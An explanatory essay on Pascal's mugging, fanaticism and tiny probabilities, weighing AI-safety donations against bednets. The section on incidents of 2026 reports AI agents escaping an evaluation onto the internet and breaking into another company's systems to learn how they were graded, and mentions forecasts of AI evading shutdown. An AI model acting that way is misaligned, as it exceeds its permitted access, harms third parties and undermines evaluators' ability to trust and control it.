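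For AI safety, it's also unclear what the prior should be. GiveWell can look at what other health charities have achieved, but nobody has a record of which past attempts to prevent extinction by a new technology worked. The adjustment makes Lewis's advice to lower outlandish estimates precise, and it explains why a well-tested figure deserves more weight than a guess of the same size, but it doesn't settle how far to lower this guess. Karnofsky later spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, so he evidently didn't think the adjustment reduced the value of that work to zero.

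### Deciding without a reliable number

A government that declines to act on AI has also made a judgement about the risk. Suppose a safety law would cost $4 billion, enough to save a million lives if bednets went on costing $4,000 per life. A minister who rejects the law for that reason, counting only people alive today, must believe that it would lower the chance of everyone dying by less than

1 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 8,000

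The minister may say that all such numbers are worthless, but has still acted as though the true one were below 1 in 8,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify the estimates they rely on. This is a respectable principle of liberal politics, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and it doesn't apply to a donor who wants to spend her own money on AI safety instead of bednets. The objections of Masrani and Karnofsky matter more in her case.

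Narayanan and Kapoor also go further than the principle allows. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed with their advice to choose policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, but wanted the policies to also do some good if the danger is great, which seems fair.

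Bengio's case for precaution does not depend on a reliable number either. His 2024 post cites the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, but it also appeals to the precautionary principle: if a harm could be severe and irreversible, and nobody can show that it is negligible, we should take care while we find out more. Stated that broadly, the principle would also support paying the mugger, since Pascal can't show that the Seventh Dimension doesn't exist. Bengio needs to add that the danger must have a plausible cause that scientists can describe and investigate. Machines that outperform people and pursue their own goals would meet that condition, unlike magic powers. Even so, the principle works best for cheap precautions such as research and monitoring. Halting AI development could itself do severe harm, for example by delaying medical treatments, so the principle would support both halting and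 continuing.

Forecasters defend their numbers mainly as a way to make disagreement visible. Karger points out that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but seldom say how big they think it is. When readers can see the experts' estimate of 6% and the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes, they can say which they find more believable and why. He accepts that both estimates may be wrong, and that nobody yet knows how to get people to forecast improbable events well. He also compares these forecasts to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s. That comparison is too favorable to extinction forecasts, because economists soon learn what inflation turned out to be.

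*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on reciprocal scoring and related methods, goes further, claiming that even if better methods improved forecasts only modestly, and only over the next one to five years, the expected number of lives saved "would be massive". A sceptic will notice that this defence of forecasting also multiplies a small improvement by an enormous stake. But anyone who doubts the claim can test within a few years whether short-range forecasts have improved.

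### What the incidents of 2026 add

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay in 2024, loss of control over AI was mostly speculative. By late 2026 there were documented small-scale cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss several in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. In one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how their work was being graded.

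These incidents are the kind of evidence that critics such as Richards had asked for. Investigators can now examine what real agents did, what they seemed to be trying to achieve and which safeguards failed. The incidents refute the view that an AI would never break out of its test environment to pursue a goal its makers had not intended.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly changed their views. They write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI would improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They also think the incidents fit one of their older predictions, that rogue behaviour would become visible while the systems were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm.

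The incidents do not provide a frequency for extinction. With good records, one could estimate how often agents escape from tests, as aviation authorities count near misses. But aviation authorities also know roughly how many near misses there are for each crash. A similar calculation for extinction would require estimates of how often an escape leads to lasting loss of control and how often that leads to everyone's death. No one has observed either step. An AI that breaks into a website has passed few of the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues described.

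The incidents could still change the forecasts. The 22 people in the institute's study were asked whether an independent body would conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that if it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Hacking a company to learn one's grade falls short of evading a shutdown, but it is closer than most sceptics expected to see so soon.

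In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to develop this view further. They now call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of sudden danger assume, and they intend to test it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

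Kapoor and colleagues favour a policy of many different defences, and making AI systems share human aims is only one of them. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand whatever goes wrong. This fits the 2024 advice to prefer measures that help across a range of risk estimates. A hospital that can keep running through a cyberattack is worth having whether the chance of extinction is 3%, 0.38% or practically nothing. But a government deciding whether to stop the development of more powerful systems does need an estimate, because stopping would cost a great deal if the danger is small and might be the only thing that helps if it is large.

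## Why do some philosophers accept fanaticism?

Philosophers who accept fanaticism hold that a chance of a large enough payoff is worth more than a certain good, however small the chance and however large the certain good. People would still disagree about this even if they agreed on the probabilities. Few of these philosophers like the conclusion, but they accept it because they think every way of avoiding it leads to something worse. Their best arguments do not assume that people should maximise expected value.

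### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a ticket for 100 years that works with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

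| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of happy years by 9.99, so each looks worth making on its own. But after 10,000 trades, she has given up a certain year for a ticket that will almost certainly fail. In the original story, she makes 50,000 trades, which leaves her with less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting the happy years, and she dies that night.

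There are only three possible responses to this, and one is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same thesis as fanaticism. A reckless person would give up 100 more years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite number of years, and so would almost certainly die immediately.

One can instead say that some trade along the way was not an improvement, a view Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. A timid theory implies that however strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, there is some payoff and some slight fall in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for. Suppose she stops after 5,000 trades. Her ticket then has a 0.6721% chance of working, the next one has a 0.6714% chance, and she must say that no number of extra years would make up for the difference.

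The remaining option is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone could then prefer every ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. But the devil could charge her a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first, and then lead her through the same trades again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option for others to discuss, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

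Ordinary life has clear cases of both faults. Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the paper describes someone who runs out of toilet paper because a car might hit him on the way to the shops, and someone who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because her lottery ticket might win. Most people think they can avoid both faults. The devil's offers are troubling because they connect the two by steps so small that nobody can say at which step the choices stop being sensible.

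### Is it so bad to refuse one trade?

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to argue that refusing a single trade to avoid the last ticket is a bigger concession than it may seem. There is a 0.1 probability that someone draws the golden ticket, in which case a machine will save 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves only 999. The next modification raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in case of a fault to 998. Each modification is surely an improvement on the version before it.

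After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and nobody if it fails. A 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people must therefore be better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Anyone who denies this has to reject one of the modifications and say that losing one life in an unlikely fault matters more than saving ten times as many people in an outcome 99 times as likely.

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that such chains work like the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Barrett thinks that some probabilities are small enough to neglect and that the boundary is vague. If so, we should expect each trade to look good and the last ticket to look bad, which is how most people see the case.

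This is a good explanation of the devil's tickets. It also solves the problem raised by the raffle as Beckstead and Thomas describe it, because 10% and 9.9% are both far above any sensible boundary. But the problem returns if the raffle starts with a probability just above the boundary. A modification would then push the chance of saving the larger number just below it, and someone who neglects such chances would have to count the one life lost but ignore the thousands gained. This must happen at some probability, even if vagueness makes it hard to say which.

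### Wilkinson's premises

Beckstead and Thomas leave their paradox unsolved. Wilkinson defends fanaticism outright, and begins by questioning the intuition against it. In experiments, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million, and other participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People evidently judge small probabilities badly, so Wilkinson gives little weight to their dislike of long shots. This is reasonable, but the experiments also weaken the intuition that each of the devil's trades is a good one, because that intuition depends on comparing probabilities too.

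Another objection to fanaticism is that long shots pay off on average only over many repetitions, and each of us has one short life. Wilkinson grants this some force when people are choosing for themselves, but argues that moral choices concern how the whole world goes. That depends on decisions by a great many people, whose long shots will sometimes succeed. For a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, this reply requires far more decision-makers than the Earth will ever have. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many, which is possible but a large assumption for the reply to depend on.

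Wilkinson's own arguments assume transitivity and totalism, the view that an outcome is better the more total value it contains, with no upper limit. The simplest argument adds Minimal Trade-Offs, the premise that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for multiplying its probability by some fixed fraction below 1, such as 0.999999. Repeating this trade leads to fanaticism, as in the devil's story. Wilkinson admits that someone might reject this premise without feeling they had lost much.

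The next premise, Scale Independence, is harder to give up. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we multiply every payoff in both by the same positive number. Wilkinson applies this rule to moral value itself, and on a totalist view the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first. It would be a bad rule for money, because a second million is worth less to most people than the first.

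Suppose a woman would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. If she would take such a gamble over saving one person for certain, then multiplying the number of lives in both options by 1,000 reverses her preference, which violates Scale Independence.

If she would take even the tiniest certain benefit over the gamble, she has a different problem. In any series of closely spaced probabilities from one in a billion up to 1, there must be two neighbours such that no payoff at the lower probability is better than even the tiniest benefit at the higher one. She would have to say that a chance of saving a trillion people is no better than a very slightly larger chance of curing one headache. People who put a ceiling on utility typically face the first problem, and people who ignore small probabilities face the second.

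### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's strongest arguments adapt an old objection to average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize average well-being. On that view, whether a couple should have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their well-being counts toward the average. This seems absurd, since the couple's choice can't affect the ancient Egyptians.

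Background Independence is the premise that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two options never changes which option is better. If it is false, some choices today depend on how much good there was in ancient Egypt, so someone might have to study ancient Egypt before deciding between a safe charity and a risky one.

The difficulty remains even if we accept Background Independence, because nobody knows exactly how well things went in the past. Wilkinson therefore uses a further premise, Stochastic Dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Almost every theory of rational choice satisfies this principle, including many that reject expected value.

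Barrett gives a small example of how events elsewhere can then matter. There are five equally likely states of the world. The safe option saves one life in every state, and the long shot saves 1,000 lives in only one. The number of distant lives, which neither option affects, varies between the states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
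| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The total is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with the safe option, and 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000 with the long shot. By Stochastic Dominance, the long shot is better once we include the distant lives, even for someone who thinks it is worse without them. The chance here is one in five, but the same construction works for any probability, however tiny, if the table has enough columns.

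In Barrett's table the distant lives depend on the same event as the long shot. Wilkinson's version doesn't need this coincidence, only very wide uncertainty about the past. Suppose the safe option adds a fixed benefit and the long shot has a 1% chance of adding something vast. Choose any target for the total value of the world. Suppose there is a 49.7% chance that the past has already reached it, a 0.3% chance that the past falls short by no more than the safe benefit, and a 50% chance that it falls further short. The safe option then reaches the target with a probability of

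49.7% + 0.3% = 50%

while the long shot reaches it with a probability of

49.7% + 1% × 50.3% = about 50.2%

If the uncertainty is spread out enough, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach every target. For the bell-shaped but unusually wide distribution that Wilkinson uses, the spread must be at least the safe benefit divided by the long shot's probability. A long shot with a one-in-a-billion chance of success would therefore be better than saving one life for certain if our uncertainty about the past had a spread of a billion lives. Someone who rejects fanaticism must let the choice depend on such uncertainty, even though neither option changes the past.

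Wilkinson makes this look worse by moving the uncertainty to the Indus Valley civilisation, which flourished between about 3300 and 1300 BCE and is less well known to archaeologists than Egypt. Background Independence implies that if years of digging could reveal exactly how much good that civilisation contained, someone who rejects fanaticism would conclude, whatever the archaeologists found, that the long shot was no better than the safe option. She knows this before the digging starts, but until it finishes she must rank the long shot higher. Wilkinson finds this much more absurd than fanaticism.

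People who reject fanaticism may also gain less than they hope. Tarsney argues that we are uncertain enough about the value of the distant universe for Stochastic Dominance to favour many long shots with probabilities of one in a billion, and probably lower. Wilkinson concludes that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it, or that "the cure is worse than the disease". Barrett, who considers infinite as well as finite payoffs, replies that few cures could be worse than fanaticism.

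### Gambles that are better than all their results

Most theoretical objections to fanaticism start from the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game saves 2 lives if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite. Under expected value theory, the game is therefore better than any of its possible outcomes, each of which saves only a finite number of people.

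Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics must accept games like this even if they reject expected value theory. Fanaticism implies that for any payoff, there is a second so large that a ½ chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a ¼ chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers all these chances together is better than each of its payoffs. The construction requires only transitivity and the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

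This also leaves a fanatic open to exploitation. Suppose a woman holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays in happy days. The coin first lands heads on the sixth toss, and she wins 64 days. A dealer offers her a new ticket for her 64 days plus a fee of one day. She accepts because the new ticket is better than any finite number of days, so she would have accepted even if she had won a million. The dealer knew before the first toss that she would end up with a ticket just like her old one, minus a day. He can repeat the trade after each game.

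No real dealer could run this scheme, because he would have to be able to provide a prize of any size. If his prizes were capped at 2⁴⁰ days, a ticket would be worth 41 days in expectation, so she would keep her 64. The scheme is still a fair objection to fanaticism as a theory of rational preference, since her preferences alone are enough to make her lose. It is less relevant to whether she would be exploited in practice.

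The mugger is a more practical threat, because he doesn't need to have the happy days, only a victim who gives some fixed probability to his having them. But fanaticism doesn't settle what that probability should be. A fanatic may think that larger promises become less credible at least as fast as they grow, or that the money in her wallet could buy a better long shot elsewhere. If neither is true, she should pay. Her opponents aren't clearly safer. As Barrett recounts, defenders of fanaticism accuse people who neglect small probabilities of making inconsistent choices over time. He answers that fanatics face nearly the same problems, which may be right but would leave both sides with problems to solve.

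Infinite payoffs cause more trouble. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite life must be better too. So fanatics should prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. They could build a finite utopia, but they spend nearly everything on research into infinite value. Each failure makes them more confident that the research is hopeless, but they keep going because they never become certain.

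In our situation the effect on behaviour may be smaller. People who want infinite value can probably do little better than help civilisation survive and flourish, which is also a good way to produce finite value. Their reasons would still be peculiar. For example, their main reason not to smoke would be that a longer life raises their chance of being alive when somebody discovers how to make life infinitely good. Avoiding lung cancer for its own sake would matter much less.

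### Russell's reply

Russell uses St Petersburg games to attack the arguments about distant places and times. Those arguments rely on separability, the principle that adding the same distant gamble to two options should not change their ranking. Russell shows that this principle, though it seems obviously true, conflicts with Stochastic Dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

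Barrett's version of the proof uses two games, Leftie and Rightie. In each, a pointer has an equal chance of stopping on the left or the right. In Leftie, left creates 2 happy lives, and right leads to coin tosses that decide whether the number is 4, 8, 16 or more, with each number half as likely as the one before. Rightie swaps the two sides. Each game has the same chance of every payoff as an ordinary St Petersburg game, so the two are equally good. Barrett then imagines that a game of Leftie is also taking place in a distant galaxy, using the same pointer and coin.

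| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total lives with Leftie here | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | … |
| Total lives with Rightie here | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 | … |

Rightie is now better, because it gives two more lives at every level of probability. But separability implies that the two games, which were equally good before, should still be equally good. So anyone who accepts Stochastic Dominance and puts no limit on the value of extra lives must sometimes let what happens in a distant galaxy determine their choice here, whether or not they accept fanaticism.

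Defenders of fanaticism can adopt a weaker version of separability that covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. This version is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and, with modest further assumptions, still leads to fanaticism. But Russell asks why anyone should believe it. The original argument for separability was that faraway events are irrelevant to our choices, which supports the full principle as much as the restricted one. Someone could also keep the full principle by supposing that each galaxy can hold only a limited amount of value, so that improvements far away can't always make up for losses here, but then fanaticism is false.

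The Indus Valley argument has a worse problem, which is clearest in Russell's 2021 working paper. Wilkinson seems to rely on a rule against predictable changes of mind. Under this rule, one option is no better than another now if it would turn out to be no better whatever we learned in answer to some question. Fanatics break this rule too. Imagine two independent St Petersburg-style games, one with slightly higher payoffs. Before anyone plays, the game with higher payoffs is better. But whatever it pays will be finite, and so worth less than the other game, still unplayed. The fanatic therefore knows in advance that she will stop preferring the game she now prefers. The rule and Stochastic Dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so they can't both be premises in a sound argument for it.

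The same two premises also rule out outcomes that are hard to compare. Russell's example is a choice between a three-day hike and a moving one-person show, where neither seems better and adding a free sticker to one doesn't change that. One bet on a coin toss gives the hike on heads and the show on tails, and a second bet on the same toss gives the reverse. The two bets are equally good, so adding a sticker to one of the prizes in the first bet makes that bet better. But however the coin lands, the choice is again between a hike and a show, and the first bet's prize is no better than the second's.

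This is a serious reply to the argument that Wilkinson considers most compelling. A defender of fanaticism could restrict the rule as well, and Russell finds that restricted versions support fanaticism, though again it is unclear why only those versions should be true. Dismissing games with infinitely many outcomes as unrealistic doesn't help much either, because Wilkinson's distribution for the uncertain past has infinitely many possible values. But Russell has not answered the raffle or the dilemma about scale. He calls every consistent view "very strange" and writes "I don't know" about whether fanaticism is true.

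### Can anyone reject every long shot?

Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti-fanaticism*, criticizes the opposite view without using infinite games. An anti-fanatic might hold that some sure improvement is better than some tiny shift in probability from one outcome to another, however bad the first outcome and however good the second. According to a summary of the paper, Tarsney argues that this can't be true if every outcome has a better and a worse alternative, getting a better outcome for sure is preferable to getting a worse one for sure, and preferences don't run in a circle.

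Suppose an anti-fanatic would always rather save a million extra lives for certain than move a one-in-a-million probability from a disaster to a paradise. A million such moves would turn a certain disaster into a certain paradise. If she chooses the extra lives at every step, she ends up preferring the disaster with 10¹² lives saved to the paradise. But the paradise could be far better than that, so she must also prefer the paradise, which makes her preferences circular.

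The argument defeats only the general form of anti-fanaticism. Someone can still reject long shots when failure means that nothing happens, while accepting them from some other starting points. Tarsney derives only a weak version of fanaticism from the argument, and he does so using premises he describes as significantly more contentious. Still, the argument does count against the common feeling that a large enough sure thing always beats a small enough chance.

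Beckstead and Thomas raise a different difficulty for people who are merely unsure whether fanaticism is true. Many philosophers think we should treat uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility across the theories we find credible. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the utilities of an outcome according to two theories, one's overall utility is then

*u* = *α*₁*u*₁ + *α*₂*u*₂

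where *α*₁ and *α*₂ are positive weights. Suppose *u*₁ can never exceed 1,000, while *u*₂ rises by 1 with every life saved. Even if *α*₂ is only a millionth, the sum has no upper limit, so a large enough payoff will outweigh any small probability. A person who is nearly certain that fanaticism is false must then choose like a fanatic.

That would end the debate in practice, but Beckstead and Thomas find the result hard to accept and treat it partly as an objection to the method. A person could instead act on whichever moral theory she finds most credible, and most people who did so would refuse the last ticket. This has drawbacks too, since she would ignore a theory she thought almost as likely to be true.

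### What a defence of fanaticism leaves open

None of these philosophers estimates the risk from AI. Russell mentions it once, alongside climate change and pandemics, as a danger that people might reduce very slightly with money that could have prevented thousands of cases of malaria. In Dyson's Wager, a choice between bednets and research on far-future computing, Wilkinson stipulates the probability that the research succeeds. A real donor would need evidence for that probability, and would also need to know that the research was more likely to do good than harm.

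Beckstead and Thomas add that they are comparing how good prospects are, without committing to the view that people must always choose the best one. A person could agree that a long shot is better than a certain good and still think it wrong to break a promise or injure someone to pursue it.

A fanatic can still reject a particular gamble with a tiny chance of success. She believes that for any probability, however small, some payoff would be large enough to justify the gamble, but the payoff on offer may be smaller than that. If she maximises expected value, she prefers a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance to saving one life for certain only if success would save more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If she were sure that the future could hold no more than the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's 2013 paper, she would save the one life.

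## Does the longtermist case survive without fanaticism?

Someone who rejects fanaticism can still act on small chances, because rejecting it only means holding that, at some point, a larger payoff stops making up for a lower probability. Whether she should prefer AI safety to bednets depends on where that point lies and on how much far-future value the case for AI safety requires, which may be less than Bostrom's figures suggest.

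Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, works out how much for a donor with $10,000. Bednets would save about 2.5 lives. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, the same money spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, so it is the better buy if the number of future lives exceeds

2.5 ÷ 10⁻¹⁰ = 25 billion

In a world of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years, AI safety would need a future of 182 years to beat bednets. Preventing pandemics would need about 900,000 years, and detecting asteroids about 600 million. The longtermist case for AI safety therefore doesn't depend on settled galaxies or conscious computers, provided that the 1 in 10 billion estimate is roughly right. Greaves and MacAskill admit that this estimate has little evidence behind it, but several ways of rejecting Pascal's mugging don't rule out an argument with numbers of this size.

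### Ignoring small probabilities

The eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, a rule philosophers now call probability discounting. Its modern defenders include Nicholas Smith, who thinks a rational person may follow it, and Bradley Monton, who thinks a rational person should. The rule needs a threshold, and Kosonen reports three that people have suggested. The last column below shows how much would have to be spent on AI safety to reach each threshold, at Greaves and MacAskill's rate of 10⁻¹⁴ per dollar.

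| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | Spending needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A man of 56 ignores his chance of dying today | $10 billion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The gap between the daily risks of death at 37 and 47 keeps nobody awake | $690 million |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | About the chance of 50 tails in a row | 5 cents |

Monton's threshold would let a longtermist dismiss the mugging and still support AI safety. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal sees a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver what he promises, which is below the threshold, so he can keep his wallet. The chance that a $100 donation to AI safety makes the difference is well above it. To reach Buffon's threshold, the same donor would need a hundred million others to give as well. Monton considers the choice of threshold subjective within reason, so two reasonable people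 could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to give.

The rule also has to specify which probabilities a person should ignore. The chance of extinction from an asteroid between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055 is negligible, and so is the chance for every other hour. Someone who ignored all of them would ignore extinction altogether, however likely it was. Kosonen calls the simple version of the rule "Naive Discounting" and prefers "Tail Discounting", which avoids this problem. Under Tail Discounting, a person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores a small amount of probability at each end, and calculates the expected value of what remains. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the answer.

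Suppose a donor has these expectations and uses Buffon's threshold of 0.01%.

| Outcome | Probability | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0 |
| A long future on Earth | 89.995% | 10¹⁴ |
| A settled galaxy | 0.005% | 10³⁶ |

She cuts off the best 0.01%, which removes the galaxy, and the worst 0.01%, which leaves extinction at 9.99%. Her $10,000 moves a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from extinction to survival, so it is worth about

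10¹⁴ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10,000 lives

Without discounting, including the galaxy would have raised this to about 6 × 10²¹ lives. Discounting removes nearly all the value of her gift, but the remaining value is still 4,000 times that of bednets.

If she thought extinction much less likely, say 0.005%, the cut at the bottom would remove it too, unless she also saw a reasonable chance of a future worse than extinction. Kosonen thinks we should see such a chance, because human and animal suffering might outweigh everything good in the world. This is an odd way to rescue the argument, because the possibility of such a future keeps extinction from being discarded but also makes preventing extinction less valuable.

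### One donor or many

Tail Discounting removes outcomes that are both extreme and unlikely. A stricter rule would exclude any tiny chance that one's action makes a difference. Our donor has a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference, so under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold she should give to bednets even if extinction is quite likely.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting tiny probabilities still doesn't undermine longtermism, because people should consider what they can achieve together. A *Summary* of the paper gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million interceptors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.995%. But if a different person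 controls each interceptor and all of them ignore chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody launches and everyone dies.

A reader of the summary asked why a utilitarian should care about the collective probability. The utilitarian's choice affects only whether her own interceptor flies, and if she can't influence the others, she can't choose what they all achieve together. She could adopt rule utilitarianism, which recommends the rules that would have the best results if everybody followed them, or she could treat her own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Both views are respectable, but each needs its own defence.

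The collective view also leaves the size of the group open. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which meets Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's. If the group includes everyone who will ever work on AI safety, their combined effect probably meets both. A critic could fairly complain that the longtermist is choosing the group to get the answer she wants. But the critic faces the problem Lewis raised about small everyday risks. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to construct a view that undermines the usual longtermist projects without also undermining seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

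### A ceiling on value

Bounded utility lets a person resist the mugger without discounting small probabilities, because it limits how much utility the mugger can promise. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms behind expected utility theory already require utility to be bounded.

Suppose that each life saved counts equally until the total reaches a ceiling, and that further lives then add nothing. With a ceiling of 10 billion lives, $10,000 for AI safety is worth at most

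10⁻¹⁰ × 10 billion = 1 life

and bednets, at 2.5 lives, are better no matter how vast the future is. With a ceiling of a trillion lives, the gift could be worth 100. The two charities tie when the ceiling is 25 billion.

Pascal can refuse the mugger if no reward is worth more than 10¹⁶ happy days (about 340 billion 80-year lifetimes), because a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of it is then worth no more than the one happy day he gets from his wallet. A ceiling between 25 billion and 340 billion lifetimes would let someone turn down the mugger and still prefer AI safety to bednets. But nobody has a good reason to choose a ceiling in that range, other than wanting both conclusions.

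The comparison changes if the ceiling applies to the total value of the world instead of to what one gift adds. A long future might come close to the ceiling by itself, in which case saving a life now would add almost nothing, while extinction would leave the total far below the ceiling. This ceiling could therefore favour preventing extinction even more strongly. But if past and distant lives have already brought the world near the ceiling, neither gift matters much, and the donor's choice of charity again depends on how much value there was in past lives, such as those in ancient Egypt.

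Kosonen rejects ethical theories that put a ceiling on value, partly because they make a person timid about large gains that are almost certain. Kosonen also shows that if well-being adds up across people, such a theory sometimes recommends gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some.

### Being cautious about risk

Many people's first thought about the mugging is that Pascal should be more averse to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory permits this. It lets a cautious person start with the value of the worst possible outcome, then multiply any gain over it by less than the probability of getting that gain. Squaring the probability, for example, makes a 50% chance of $100 count for $25 instead of $50.

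Squaring probabilities turns the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ into 10⁻³², so he must offer more, which he can do if value has no upper limit. But squaring can give more weight to a donation to AI safety, because the donor is adding to a chance of survival that is already high. If that chance is 90%, its square is 0.81, and adding 10⁻¹⁰ to the chance raises the square by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A cautious donor who squares probabilities therefore gives the donation nearly twice its usual weight, much as a cautious homeowner pays more for insurance.

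This assumes that survival turns out well. Richard Pettigrew used Buchak's theory to argue that a sufficiently risk-averse utilitarian might prefer to hasten extinction, because a long future could be a miserable one. Suppose that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +20. With squared probabilities it is

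−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28

so the cautious person prefers extinction. With only a 10% chance of misery, the figure would be +62 and she would want humanity to survive. Risk aversion therefore gives little help to a critic who wants to leave the far future out of the decision. It makes the far future's worst possibilities matter more.

### Doubting claims to great influence

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested instead lowering the probability of any claim that puts one person in a position to affect vast numbers of others. If the fate of *N* people depends on a single person, only about one in *N* can be that person, so the claim should start with a probability of about 1/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives an expected value of about one life, however large a number the mugger names.

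Longtermists also claim unusual influence for people alive today. Suppose that 10²⁴ people will ever live, and that the ten billion or so living this century determine whether the rest exist. Someone picked at random from all of them has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of belonging to this century. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $10,000 for AI safety is worth 10¹⁴ lives, and the penalty would reduce that to

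10¹⁴ × 10⁻¹⁴ = 1 life

which is less than bednets save.

It is doubtful whether we should apply the penalty in this way. We have excellent evidence that we live early in any long human future, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's word. A defender of the penalty can reply that our early position would itself be surprising if the future were vast. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether we should reason as though we were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live, and whether the penalty answers the longtermist depends on that dispute. Yudkowsky later raised another difficulty, which is that a penalty strong enough to defeat the mugger's largest numbers would also stop his victim from believing him even after he had torn open the sky and shown his powers.

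### When a long shot is optional

Most of these rules require Pascal to refuse. Tarsney thinks the common intuition is weaker, that Pascal may pay but doesn't have to. His theory forbids an option only if another is better by Stochastic Dominance, the principle Wilkinson also uses.

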